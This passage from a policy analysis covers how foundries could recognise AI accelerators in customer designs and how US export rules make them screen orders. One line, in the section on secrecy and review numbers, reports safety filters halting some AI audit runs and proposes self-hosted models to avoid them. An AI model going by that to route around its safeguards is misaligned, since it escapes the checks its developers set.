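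A foundry has to accept or refuse an order before there is a finished chip to test. If it used the specifications of the intended product, a customer could order H20s and receive wafers that could also be made into H100s. A freeze would therefore have to rate each die as if every circuit on it were working. The H20 would then count as an H100, and gaming chips would also be rated higher. With all 768 of its tensor cores active instead of 680, the RTX 5090's die would have a TPP of about 7,600 at the same clock speed, still well below the H100's. But TPP also depends on clock speed, which a designer can set after the foundry has printed the die.

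## What can a foundry tell from the design a customer sends?

A foundry would have to identify the circuits on a die before it could rate the die as if they all worked. Before production starts, its main evidence is the design file. Shapes on some of the file's layers define the transistors, and shapes on the others define the wiring at each level or the vertical connections between levels.

### From source code to shapes

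Engineers draw few of these shapes by hand. They describe the chip in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, in which one line might multiply two numbers and store the result. Software translates the code into a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them. (A gate is a tiny circuit for one logical operation, such as AND.) More software then places the gates on the die and draws the wires.

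Most gates come from a library of standard cells, ready-drawn layouts that the foundry or one of its partners supplies along with larger blocks such as memory arrays. A foundry can therefore recognise most of the individual cells and memory blocks in a customer's file, but working out what thousands of cells do together is much harder. *HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI agents understand unfamiliar hardware, lists the information lost at each step from source code to layout. Translating the source code into gates loses the names, the division into modules and the grouping of bits into numbers, so one multiplication becomes hundreds of unlabelled gates. Placement then turns the connections into geometry. Some files still carry the designer's names for blocks, but a designer can delete or change them.

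The file leaves out the chip's purpose, its firmware (built-in software), its clock speed, and which units the designer will switch off later. A foundry can still estimate an upper limit on the clock speed. Its cell library lists the delay of each gate, so software can find the slowest chain of gates that a signal must pass through in one clock cycle.

### What the Commerce Department concluded

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security decided not to rely on foundries' use of design files to enforce its export limits. It understood that contracts could forbid a foundry from analysing confidential material such as a design file, even where the file would clarify the chip's use and performance. It also found performance hard to assess from the file.

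The Bureau preferred two facts that are easier to verify. A foundry knows the process node because it runs the process, and it can confirm the transistor count with the company that packages the chip. The Bureau's rule defines each die's "approximated" transistor count as the die's area multiplied by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. A foundry can calculate this from the die's outline, so it can comply without studying the circuits.

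But this count is in effect a measure of area. It includes blank regions and "dummy" transistors, which do no computing. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the US industry's trade group, says chipmakers add dummies so that etching and polishing act evenly across the die, and it asked the Bureau to exclude them. Even an exact count wouldn't show what the transistors do. The RTX 5090 gaming die has 92 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, yet the H100's TPP is more than twice as high.

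### How a fuller review could work

A foundry with permission to open the file could learn much more, starting with the size of the die. A die close to the reticle limit deserves attention, but a small one isn't necessarily harmless, because a packager can join several into one product.

Software would then count the transistors accurately by adding up the known number in each library cell and leaving out dummies that connect to nothing.

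Next, the foundry has to find the multiply-accumulate units. In an accelerator, these often form a regular grid surrounded by memory blocks. Layout formats can store a block once and list every position where it recurs, so the repeats are easy to find if the designer has kept that structure. Otherwise, the software has to reconstruct the netlist from the shapes and search it for groups of gates that perform the same function.

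The reviewer would also look for connections to memory and other chips. HBM's many data wires need a dense patch of contacts and driver circuits on the processor. Fast links between accelerators need rows of high-speed transmitters and receivers, usually near the edge of the die. A die without an HBM interface might still reach HBM through a neighbouring die. The Semiconductor Industry Association acknowledges this by proposing to exempt small chips only if they have neither HBM nor an equivalent, such as a die-to-die connection.

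The foundry can use the number of arithmetic units to calculate the highest TPP the die could reach. It would compare this maximum with the customer's declaration, which should give the number of units, their number formats, the intended clock speed and the type of memory. A large unexplained difference would be a reason to hold the order.

Test results come last, once the first wafers are finished. They show which units work and how fast the chip runs, and the foundry can compare both with the declaration. Tests can't replace every earlier step, though. The Semiconductor Industry Association points out that a company that only tests chips cannot validate the transistor count, whereas the company that packages them can. (Whether an outside inspector could match finished chips to approved designs is a separate problem.)

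### Calculating the ceiling

The calculation uses the TPP formula with a count of multiply-accumulate units in place of an advertised speed:

TPP ceiling = 2 × number of units × clock speed in hertz × bit length ÷ 1,000,000,000,000

If a die has 500,000 units for 8-bit numbers and we assume a clock speed of 2 gigahertz, each unit does two billion multiply-accumulates a second, so together they do 1,000 trillion. Multiplying the 1,000 by 2 and then by 8 gives a TPP of 16,000, about the same as an H100's.

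A phone chip with a TPP of 280 needs far fewer units. Dividing 280 by 2 and by 8 gives 17.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second, which takes 8,750 units at two billion each. The table does the same for other chips from the previous section. Real chips run at various speeds and mix number formats, so the figures show relative scale, not the actual number of units on each die.

| Chip | TPP | Equivalent 8-bit units at 2 GHz |
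|---|---|---|
| Apple A18 Pro, phone | 280 | 8,750 |
| RTX 5070, mid-range gaming | 1,980 | 62,000 |
| Intel Xeon 6980P, server CPU | 4,190 | 131,000 |
| RTX 5090, gaming | 6,700 | 209,000 |
| Nvidia H100, accelerator | 15,800 | 494,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin, accelerator with two compute dies | 140,000 | 4,400,000 |

The H100 needs 56 times as many units as the phone chip. No plausible error in the assumed clock speed could hide a difference that large. A chip with only 8,750 units would have to run at 34 gigahertz, far faster than any processor on sale, to reach even the export limit of 4,800. If a designer called an H100-class die a phone processor, anyone who counted its multipliers would find hundreds of thousands more than a phone processor needs.

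A reviewer needs to count the multipliers because they take up little room. An 8-bit unit needs roughly 500 gates: 64 to multiply the individual bits, and nearly 90 adders of about five gates each to combine the results and keep a running total. Half a million units would contain some 250 million gates, or about two billion transistors. That is only 2 or 3 per cent of the H100's total, so a large chip of another kind would have room for them, and its size alone wouldn't reveal them. The units would also need registers, on-chip memory and wide data paths to supply them with data, and these leave large, regular patterns in the layout. For text generation, they would need fast external memory too. A reviewer who looks for all of these features together has a much better chance of spotting an AI accelerator than one who relies on a single number.

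### Where borderline chips defeat it

The ceiling is less useful for chips near the limit. Under a limit of 10,000, the RTX 5090's full die would pass at its normal speed of 2.4 gigahertz but fail at 3.2 gigahertz, where its TPP would be about 10,100. The foundry can estimate how fast the circuits could run, but their actual speed also depends on the voltage and cooling in the final product, which the customer chooses. A cautious foundry would assume the highest speed and refuse some ordinary gaming and server chips. If it accepted the customer's figure instead, it would again have to trust the customer.

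A reviewer can't tell what a chip is for even from an exact count of its multipliers. A gaming processor and an accelerator designed to stay just below the limit could have the same number. A designer could also add ray-tracing units and display circuits to a chip meant mainly for data centres, though these would take up some area. And when a company sells one die in both gaming and workstation cards, as Nvidia does, the design is the same for both uses.

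Dies meant to be combined are also hard for a foundry to judge. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes a customer who orders dies just under a transistor threshold and then has another company package them into a product above the performance limit. The foundry can see from the layout that a die can connect to others, but not how many the packager will join.

### Experiments on recognising circuits

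A review of this kind needs software that can find multipliers among millions of unlabelled gates. Researchers have worked on the problem for decades, mostly to detect tampering and stolen designs. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) surveys 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering. Much of this work starts from a finished chip, which researchers grind away layer by layer and photograph with an electron microscope. Only four of the papers dealt with chips from the 22-nanometre generation or later, and none with the newest type of transistor. A foundry doesn't need to grind down or photograph a chip, because it has the original shapes.

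Netlist analysis usually begins with software grouping gates that sit close together, share control signals or have similar circuits feeding them. The software then tries to name each group, for example by comparing it with a library of known adders and multipliers, or by using a formal checker to prove that it does the same thing as one of them. The later steps, working out the complete algorithm and then its purpose, have received little attention. Karadağ and colleagues found no method that automates the whole process. They also report that many analysis algorithms assume conditions that real chips don't meet, such as netlists that contain only arithmetic. They could reproduce the key results of only seven of the 187 papers.

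Results on individual steps look good but depend heavily on the circuit. *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* (2023) describes an earlier tool, by Subramanyan and colleagues, that identified components covering between 45 and 94 per cent of the gates in real-world designs. *AppGNN* (2022), by Bücher, Alrahis and colleagues, tests a neural network that labels each gate with the kind of circuit it belongs to. Its largest training set had 19 circuits combining adders, multipliers and similar units (51,472 gates in all, or about 2,700 each). The network labelled 98 per cent of gates correctly in ordinary adders, but only 53 per cent in approximate ones, which save area and power by allowing small errors. A new training method raised the figure to 81 per cent for one family of approximate adders. AI chip designers have a legitimate reason to use approximate arithmetic,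 because neural networks tolerate small errors.

High accuracy can also hide poor results when the target is rare. *RELIC-GNN* (Pan, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes software that looks for the registers controlling a circuit's sequence of operations. (A register stores data between clock cycles.) In its largest test, the software analysed a digital-signature circuit with 1.32 million gates within 16 hours on a desktop computer. It classified 98.5 per cent of the circuit's 113,432 registers correctly. But only ten were control registers, and the software flagged about 1,700 registers to catch them.

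*Word-Level Structure Identification In FPGA Designs Using Cell Proximity Information* (2023) has the same problem. It uses the positions of cells to work out which ones handle bits of the same number, in designs of about 13,000 to 24,000 cells. Its accuracy is 99.8 per cent because nearly all pairs of cells are unrelated, but in a typical design it found only about 15 per cent of the pairs that belong together. A foundry that screened designs for accelerators would need to know how many accelerators it missed and how many ordinary chips it stopped, and it couldn't work out either number from overall accuracy alone.

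### What AI agents have changed

Studies from November 2026 show rapid progress in recovering readable code from netlists. Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026), in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, removed all names from netlists, split each netlist into small pieces and had AI agents rewrite the pieces as readable code. A formal checker accepted a rewrite only if it could prove that the code behaved the same as the gates. The method succeeded for 17 of 21 pairings of an AI model with a circuit, compared with 6 when a model received the whole netlist at once. The largest circuit recovered was a 20,794-gate part of an Intel 80386 processor, which an earlier version of the method recovered in one of two runs, at a cost of about $25.

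*RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) focused on arithmetic, which is what a foundry would most want to find. An AI model chose which tests to run on a circuit, proposed a formula and revised it when a checker found a mismatch. It recovered exact descriptions of all 30 circuits from a 2022 design contest. It also identified an exponential function in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, from a table of inputs and outputs. These circuits have no registers, so a foundry would have to apply the method to one arithmetic block at a time.

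Zhou and colleagues ran the test closest to the foundry's own task. They designed a small accelerator of about 1,900 gates for softmax, the step in which a language model turns scores into probabilities, and produced a layout for a 7-nanometre process. They removed the names and gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the layout. The AI rebuilt the netlist, correcting a mistake it made along the way, and recognised the main parts of the calculation. In under ten minutes it wrote code that matched the original on every output for more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles.

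Nobody has published a test on a complete AI accelerator. The case study in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) uses a real design, Nvidia's open-source NVDLA, but the software searched for security flaws in the source code of one control module from a known chip. By the estimate above, the multipliers alone in an H100-class chip have about 250 million gates, about 190 times as many as the signature circuit and 12,000 times as many as the 80386 circuit.

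The foundry's job is easier than the chip's size suggests, however. Half a million multipliers would cost around $300,000 to analyse if every gate cost as much as in the 80386 experiment, but they are mostly copies, so an agent could work out one and ordinary software could count the rest. The foundry could also require customers to label every large block in the file. Checking those labels is much easier than identifying the blocks from nothing, and it doesn't require readable code for the whole chip. If a customer labelled a region as a video decoder, a formal checker could compare the region with the source code for that decoder.

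Attempts to disguise a circuit without changing what it does had little effect in these experiments. Zhou and colleagues rearranged the gates of a test circuit and hid some of its internal signals, and found no clear drop in the agents' success, though each comparison used only a few runs. Efe and colleagues got similar results. But when a circuit needed a secret key to work properly, it was not possible to prove what the original design was. A foundry could respond by refusing to make any large block that its owner won't unlock for review.

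### Chips that get their function later

Some chips have no fixed function for a reviewer to find. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a grid of general-purpose logic blocks and switchable wires. Karadağ and colleagues explain that its function usually comes from a configuration file, which the chip must reload each time it powers up. The foundry never receives that file. The owner can use the same FPGA to process radio signals one day and run a neural network the next.

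*SoK* cites research on recognising functional blocks directly from configuration files, and *A Deep Learning-Based FPGA Function Block Detection Method* (2020) applies image-recognition networks to the task. These methods could help someone inspect a data centre, but they could not help a foundry decide whether to make the chip.

A foundry can still calculate a performance ceiling for part of an FPGA. Many FPGAs include fixed multipliers, which a reviewer can count as in any other chip. The general-purpose logic can also form multipliers, which are much larger and slower, so the reviewer would have to estimate how many would fit. A freeze could treat the largest FPGAs separately, since counting their gates gives only a rough idea of what they can do.

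### Secrecy and the number of designs

Customers have good reasons to restrict what a foundry may examine. A layout contains years of engineering work, and Efe and colleagues list foundries among the parties who could recover and reuse a design. As AI agents make recovering designs easier, a general right to analyse every file would become more valuable to a dishonest employee. Such a right could also expose circuit blocks the customer licensed from other companies.

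To limit how much of the design is exposed under a freeze, approved software could run on an isolated computer and report only a few results, such as the die area, the number of multipliers, the types of interface and the TPP ceiling. Engineers would look at the layout only when those results conflicted with the customer's declaration. An outside inspector would need some way to trust the software, though. Karadağ and colleagues describe the same difficulty in government work on reverse engineering, where agencies have to trust contractors' results because the tools and data are proprietary.

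The number of reviews seems manageable. Even if all 12,682 of TSMC's products in 2025 had been new designs on advanced processes, that would mean only about 50 reviews per working day. The true number must be far lower, since the total includes older processes and products that TSMC has made for years, but TSMC doesn't say how many new leading-edge designs it receives. A quick check of node and die size would exempt many designs from the full review. For revised designs, software could compare the new file with the approved one, so that only the changes are examined.

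Prototypes add to the total. The Semiconductor Industry Association says several customers often share one wafer to test their designs, with a few hundred dies of each per batch. It asked the Bureau to exempt these wafers because so few dies can't support serious AI work. Under a freeze, a foundry could likewise let small prototype runs through and finish its review before volume production.

AI agents could do much of the routine work, but the foundry's instructions matter. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, a change in the instructions led agents to build a model from the written specification and compare its behaviour with the chip's. They spent 2 per cent of their steps analysing the netlist, down from 33 per cent, while their success rate stayed about the same. An agent that began with the customer's declaration might therefore confirm that the chip does what the customer says but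 miss what else it can do. It would be safer for the foundry to have the agent count the arithmetic units before giving it the declaration.

To audit designs with AI models, foundries would also need permission from AI developers, or models they can run themselves. Safety filters stopped 7 of 44 runs when GPT-6.1-sol audited one of the test circuits, because the work resembled a cyberattack. Running a model on the foundry's own computers would avoid those interruptions and keep customers' designs inside the company.

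## How do export rules make foundries screen orders, and how well has it worked?

Foundries already screen orders for AI accelerators, because US export rules also cover chips that factories abroad make with American tools or software. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which sets the performance limits described earlier, told foundries that a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM probably needed a licence, whatever performance the customer claimed. A foundry that received such an order had to ask about the product's use, buyer and destination. If the answers didn't show whether the product needed a licence, the foundry had to ask BIS for an opinion or apply for a licence.

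By January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed its performance limits. The warning sign did not help foundries identify those orders. It also described a finished product, but a foundry often ships bare dies to another company that adds the HBM later.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

Huawei, a Chinese electronics company, designs AI accelerators called Ascend. A US export ban on Huawei has barred TSMC from making them since 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found that TSMC had made a key processor die inside the Ascend 910B and 910C.

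The order had come from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. In a letter to BIS, the House Select Committee on China (2026) describes Sophgo as a front for Huawei that bought the dies in 2023 and 2024 as if they were for its own products. In 2024, Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. In January 2025, BIS added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to its Entity List of foreign companies that face special licence requirements.

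The committee puts the number of dies in the millions and the value of the wafers at roughly $500 million, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis. These figures are consistent with each other. If a 7-nanometre wafer costs about $10,000, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers, and 50 working dies on each would make 2.5 million. TSMC faces a potential penalty of $1 billion. US law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the goods, which would also be about $1 billion.

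TSMC had the design file and made the masks, so it had enough evidence to tell what the die could do. Public estimates put the 910B at 320 trillion 16-bit operations a second or more, a TPP of at least 5,100. By the method in the previous section, that is equivalent to roughly 160,000 8-bit multipliers running at 2 gigahertz, about 18 times as many as in a phone chip. Counting the multipliers would probably have alerted TSMC, but the 2023 rules did not require a count. According to the committee, a front company could simply lie to a foundry about a chip's specifications and its final user.

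### The presumption and the ways around it

Since 31 January 2025, the Foundry Due Diligence Rule has required foundries to presume that certain logic chips are AI chips in the upper band of 3A090 and that their designers intend them for data centres. The presumption covers every logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a newer one, and any other logic chip with non-planar transistors. A phone chip therefore does not qualify for the exemption for chips not meant for data centres until someone rebuts the presumption.

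The presumption applies mainly when a foundry sends chips to the designer or to an outside packager (an OSAT). It does not apply to finished computers. A foundry can overcome it by showing that the chip comes from a designer BIS trusts, by packaging the chip itself and certifying its transistor count, or by having an approved OSAT do the same.

BIS trusts two groups of designers, and it has vetted those in one group, the "approved" designers, individually. Its first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek, which design phone chips; Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet, which design accelerators; and Boeing, Sony and Tesla. A committee of several government agencies considers each company's compliance record, ownership, history of buying advanced chips and ability to keep chips from being diverted. Companies cannot join if they or their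 ultimate parent are based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, because BIS believes they may come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

"Authorised" designers have not yet been through this vetting. They must be based in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that BIS considers low-risk, and they can't have a parent in an excluded country. They must also give the foundry information about themselves, which it passes on to BIS. This status was meant to be temporary. The rules would have required designers to apply for approval from 13 April 2026, and let them keep the status for only 180 days after applying. Days before that deadline, BIS (2026) postponed it to 31 December 2026.

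For each authorised designer, the foundry fills in a vetting form. The form covers whether the designer is a genuine business, whether it appears on government screening lists, and who else is involved in the deal. It also covers suspicious signs, such as a freight company named as the final destination or a customer that seems to be paying too much. If the foundry can't explain a "yes", it must investigate before going ahead. Within a month of the end of each quarter, it must also send BIS a report with the designer's name, the products, their model numbers if known, and the quantities sold.

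These checks would have made Sophgo's order harder to place. As a Chinese company, it could not have become an approved or authorised designer, and a front company in Taiwan would have had to answer questions about its ownership. But the form covers the customer and the deal, and doesn't require anyone to count the chip's multipliers.

### Estimating transistors from area

If the designer is neither approved nor authorised, the finished package must have fewer than 30 billion transistors. This limit stays the same for packages with HBM, but for those without it, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. BIS's explanation of the rule gives no figure for 2028.

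The company that packages the chip must certify its transistor count. That can be the foundry, if it does the packaging outside China and the other excluded countries, or a packaging company that BIS has approved. The first approved list had 24 names, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC. The count includes every die in the package, so a customer can't get under the limit by splitting a large chip into smaller dies and packaging them together.

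For each die, they use the approximated count described earlier, which depends only on the die's area and the process. This count can be well above the real number of transistors. For example, if the H100's process can fit 140 million transistors into a square millimetre, the chip's 814 square millimetres count as 114 billion transistors. It actually has 80 billion, because no designer fills a whole die at the highest possible density.

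The table shows how large a die can be before it reaches the 2023 or the 2025 limit. The densities are round numbers close to published estimates for TSMC's processes.

| Process | Assumed density, million per mm² | Die area at 30 billion, mm² | Die area at 50 billion, mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 30 | 1,000 | 1,670 |
| 7 nm | 90 | 330 | 560 |
| 5 nm | 140 | 210 | 360 |
| 3 nm | 200 | 150 | 250 |

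At 16 nanometres, only a package with several dies could fail the test, because a single die with 30 billion transistors would exceed the reticle limit. At 3 nanometres, a die of just 150 square millimetres fails, and that is less than one and a half times the size of a phone chip.

BIS considers it "very unlikely" that a package below the limit is an advanced AI chip. That assumption was reasonable for older designs but is weaker for Nvidia's Rubin, which does more arithmetic per transistor. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,800, so 30 billion transistors used in the same way would give a TPP of about 5,900. Rubin has 336 billion transistors and a TPP of 140,000, so 30 billion would give about 12,500, nearly four-fifths of the H100's TPP. Forty billion, the limit from 2029 for packages without HBM, would give a higher TPP than the H100's.

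Real chips don't shrink this neatly, because memory connections and control circuits take up room on a small die too. A chip that passes the count still can't legally be exported to China without a licence if it exceeds the performance limits. But the foundry no longer has to presume that such a chip exceeds them, and is left relying on the designer's word, as it was with Sophgo.

### Three orders

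Suppose Qualcomm orders a 3-nanometre phone chip with an area of 105 square millimetres. The process is newer than 16 nanometres, so the foundry must initially presume that the chip is a data-centre accelerator. But Qualcomm is an approved designer and can certify the chip's TPP and performance density, so the foundry can ship it without a transistor count or a quarterly report. If a count had been required, the chip would have passed with about 21 billion transistors.

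The next order is for a 250-square-millimetre laptop processor on the same process. If it comes from Apple or AMD, it goes through the same way as the phone chip. If it comes from a new company in Taiwan, the foundry completes the vetting form and includes the order in its next report. But if the designer is based in a country outside BIS's low-risk groups, the foundry can clear the chip only by its transistor count. That count is an estimated 50 billion, well over the limit, so the foundry must treat the processor as an AI accelerator.

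Suppose a start-up in Taiwan orders an accelerator with HBM and a 600-square-millimetre die on a 5-nanometre process. The chip has an estimated 84 billion transistors, and its purpose is undisputed. The start-up qualifies as an authorised designer, so the foundry fills in the form, reports the sale and makes the chip. The chip remains subject to export controls, but a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing lets the foundry send it to a private company for packaging, as long as neither that company nor its owner is based in an excluded country. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept this exception when it revised the rules in November 2026.

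The rule can block the laptop chip while letting the accelerator through. This makes sense for a policy that aims to keep accelerators away from China, but a freeze on making accelerators would need to block the accelerator and allow the laptop chip.

### What the industry objected to

In its March 2025 comments on the rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to leave out dummy transistors and to exempt shared prototype wafers. Shared wafers are especially awkward under this rule because the designers on one wafer can each have a different status.

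The association also wanted relief for small chips. A 16-nanometre chip of 20 square millimetres has about 600 million transistors by the rule's method. A package would need 50 of them to reach the limit, yet the foundry must presume that each is a data-centre chip and collect evidence that it isn't. The burden falls mostly on makers of cheap, simple parts, for which the paperwork costs more relative to their value.

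Its objection about timing is harder to fix. The packager has to certify what a finished package contains, but the foundry needs that certification before it ships the dies for packaging, so the packager can only describe what the customer has ordered. BIS can check later whether the package matched the description, but by then the dies have left the foundry. A freeze that relied on packagers to count transistors or memory stacks would have the same problem, unless it made the foundry responsible for the dies until packaging was complete.

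According to the think tank CSIS, in *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, foundries had found it very hard to detect false statements about a chip's performance, so BIS wanted information from several companies to see for itself who was ordering what. Quarterly reports and information from packagers let it compare the companies' accounts. If a designer reports a small networking chip and the packager later receives HBM for it, someone can notice the mismatch.

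### A dispute over whether the rule still applied

For over a year, the rule's legal force was uncertain. Presuming that a chip is an AI chip only matters if such a chip needs a licence. The worldwide licence requirement came from a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS also issued in January 2025. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule.

The House committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, warned BIS in a letter on 6 August 2026 that foundries might conclude they no longer had to screen orders from designers outside China. They could then ship bare dies to companies that BIS had never vetted, as TSMC had done with Sophgo. Moolenaar asked BIS to confirm the requirement in published guidance or write it into a new rule. He added that, as far as the committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had followed the screening rule all along.

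The committee also asked whether BIS had found any cases of diversion by companies that ignored the screening requirements. No case on the scale of Sophgo's has become public since January 2025. That is encouraging, but Huawei obtained dies for over a year before TechInsights opened an Ascend processor, so a similar scheme could take a long time to discover.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS replaced parts of this system with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the presumption for foundries and packagers, so they must still screen orders. For some designers, it also removes ways of overcoming the presumption.

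The change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised and are based in places where AI chips need a US licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it is meant to give the government more oversight of companies that use advanced foundries in third countries. China is the main target, but the rule also requires licences for AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The rule also covers designers whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by ordering through a foreign subsidiary.

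A low transistor count no longer easily exempts these customers' chips from needing a licence. Before 19 November, TSMC could clear some Chinese designs by checking their computing power and other technical features, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), which carries a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Since then, TSMC has had to presume that advanced chips from affected Chinese customers are controlled, and those chips need a licence unless another exception applies.

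TSMC responded quickly by telling staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below until the customers obtain US licences. Chinese designers can generally still use its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, but not with HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC also checks where customers operate, who owns them, which company will package the chips and how the chips will travel. These checks cover orders placed through companies in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia. A foundry can evidently stop a whole class of orders within days if it can identify them by customer and process.

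Samsung has also paused some shipments. The Korean report *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) cites the Financial Times, which named Baidu's chip business Kunlun and TikTok's owner ByteDance as Samsung customers. Not all of their orders have stopped, and the number of chips on hold is unknown. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes concern that Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers will lose business because approved packagers can no longer clear as many orders.

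### Phone and car chips on hold

The Xring O3, a phone processor from the Chinese company Xiaomi, is an example of how the November rule applies to an ordinary chip. AsiaOne's *Xiaomi launches new Xring chip, partners with TSMC for production, sources say* (2026) reports that Xiaomi unveiled the O3 on 24 August 2026, a year after its first, the Xring O1, and wants to depend less on outside chip suppliers. Domain-b's *Xiaomi launches new Xring chip, deepening push into in-house processors* (2026) reports that TSMC is to make the O3 on a 3-nanometre process.

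Xiaomi could not be an approved or authorised designer, but its phone chips were small enough to pass the transistor count. Xiaomi said its O1 phone chip had 19 billion transistors, and the rule's method gives 22 billion for its die of about 109 square millimetres. Unless the O3 is much larger, an approved packager could have cleared it until 18 November. The Japanese phone site すまほん!! points out in *中国メーカー独自SoC「玄戒O3」に危機？* (2026) that the O3 may now need an American licence. It is unclear whether TSMC has held back any O3 chips.

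The chip was the same before and after 19 November. If Xiaomi builds the same phone with a Qualcomm processor made on the same TSMC process, TSMC can ship the processor without a licence because Qualcomm is an approved designer. The rule distinguishes the two phone chips by who designed them, although both have a tiny fraction of an accelerator's arithmetic capacity.

Driving chips are harder to clear because they are larger. When the carmaker Nio announced its NX9031 driving chip in 2023, it said the chip had more than 50 billion transistors and used a 5-nanometre process. That count is above even the 40-billion limit planned for 2029, so a packager's count could not have cleared the chip under the 2025 rule either. Smaller Chinese driving chips could pass under that rule, but they now face the same presumption as Xiaomi's phone chip. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments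 to Chinese designers*, lists car, phone and television chips among those under threat, including some made on decade-old processes.

The delays may also affect companies outside China. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC paused shipments to several Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it checked whether they complied. An industry source quoted by the Financial Times expected the US government to license consumer phone chips, but warned that waiting for licences could seriously disrupt production. Phone makers plan launches around delivery dates, so a licence can still come too late.

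### Missed accelerators and false alarms

Any screening system will miss some accelerators and stop some ordinary chips. The 2023 warning sign did badly at catching accelerators, since millions of Ascend dies got past it. There is little evidence that it delayed much ordinary production, since it flagged only very large products with HBM.

The January 2025 rule seems to have done better on both. BIS expected most designers to qualify as approved or authorised, because their countries provide the vast majority of foundries' revenue, and other designers' chips could pass if they had few enough transistors. But Chinese companies could still get some AI chips made abroad. A source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November 2026. Those orders may have been legal, because foundries could make chips below the performance limits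 for Chinese customers, but under a freeze on all accelerators each order would have been a miss.

The November rule should stop most of the remaining Chinese accelerators, but with more false alarms, since it should also stop many phone, television and car chips from the same group of customers. As of early December, the rule is about two weeks old, so it is too soon to say how many ordinary chips it will delay or how quickly BIS will license them. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

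Only a minority of the world's chip designers now face the stricter presumption, and their competitors can supply many of the same products. If a freeze took away every designer's easy ways to avoid that presumption, the delays to phones and cars would spread to the whole market, and no approved supplier would be left to make up the shortfall.

### Trusting the customer or recognising the chip

Most of the export system depends on trust. BIS considers whether a designer is honest, who owns it and where the chips will end up. Its approved list includes Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon, which Epoch AI identifies as the four leading accelerator designers. A foundry can therefore make most of the world's accelerators without counting their transistors. This is acceptable in an export rule because these companies may sell accelerators to most of the world and have little reason to pass them off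 as other chips.

Under a freeze, established designers would have the strongest reason to disguise accelerators as other chips. Nvidia could lose most of its business if it could no longer make accelerators, and it has the skills to design one that looks like a gaming chip. The same would be true of any designer that earned its good record when it had no reason to disguise its chips. BIS's list would still help identify fake companies, but a foundry couldn't use it to decide which of Nvidia's orders to refuse.

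The transistor count is the only part of the system based on the chip itself, and a freeze could apply it to every customer. The table applies it to some of the chips discussed earlier, using the densities assumed above. The last row is a hypothetical die with the same arithmetic capacity per square millimetre as Rubin.

| Chip | Area, mm² | Approximated transistors, billion | Under 30 billion? | TPP |
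|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A18 Pro, phone | 105 | 21 | Yes | 280 |
| RTX 5070, mid-range gaming | 263 | 37 | No | 1,980 |
| RTX 5090, gaming | 750 | 105 | No | 6,700 |
| Nvidia H100, accelerator | 814 | 114 | No | 15,800 |
| Nvidia Rubin, accelerator | 1,700 | 340 | No | 140,000 |
| Small die with Rubin's density | 148 | 30 (just under) | Yes | 12,000 |

If the transistor limit applied to everyone, it would work poorly as a size-based freeze, because it would stop a mid-range gaming card but allow an accelerator with six times the card's TPP. A lower limit would stop that small accelerator, but lowering it much further would also stop phone chips, which by this estimate have more than two-thirds as many transistors as the accelerator.

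The presumption would be more useful to a freeze than the count. It makes the customer prove that a chip isn't an accelerator, so the foundry doesn't have to prove that it is, which is the hard part with borderline designs. A freeze could keep the presumption but change the evidence needed to overcome it. A clean record or a small die would no longer be enough. The customer would have to let the foundry's software count the arithmetic units and check the memory connections. An order from Apple or Nvidia would go through the same review as one from Xiaomi.

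## Are memory and packaging easier to police than wafers?

A freeze could also target high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. Almost every current accelerator needs both, and few other chips use either. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 per cent of the world's HBM by value and over 90 per cent of the capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging, but only about 12 per cent of 3- to 5-nanometre wafers. Blocking HBM and CoWoS that year would have stopped production of most accelerators without affecting nearly all phone and PC chips.

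### How Epoch AI estimates the shares

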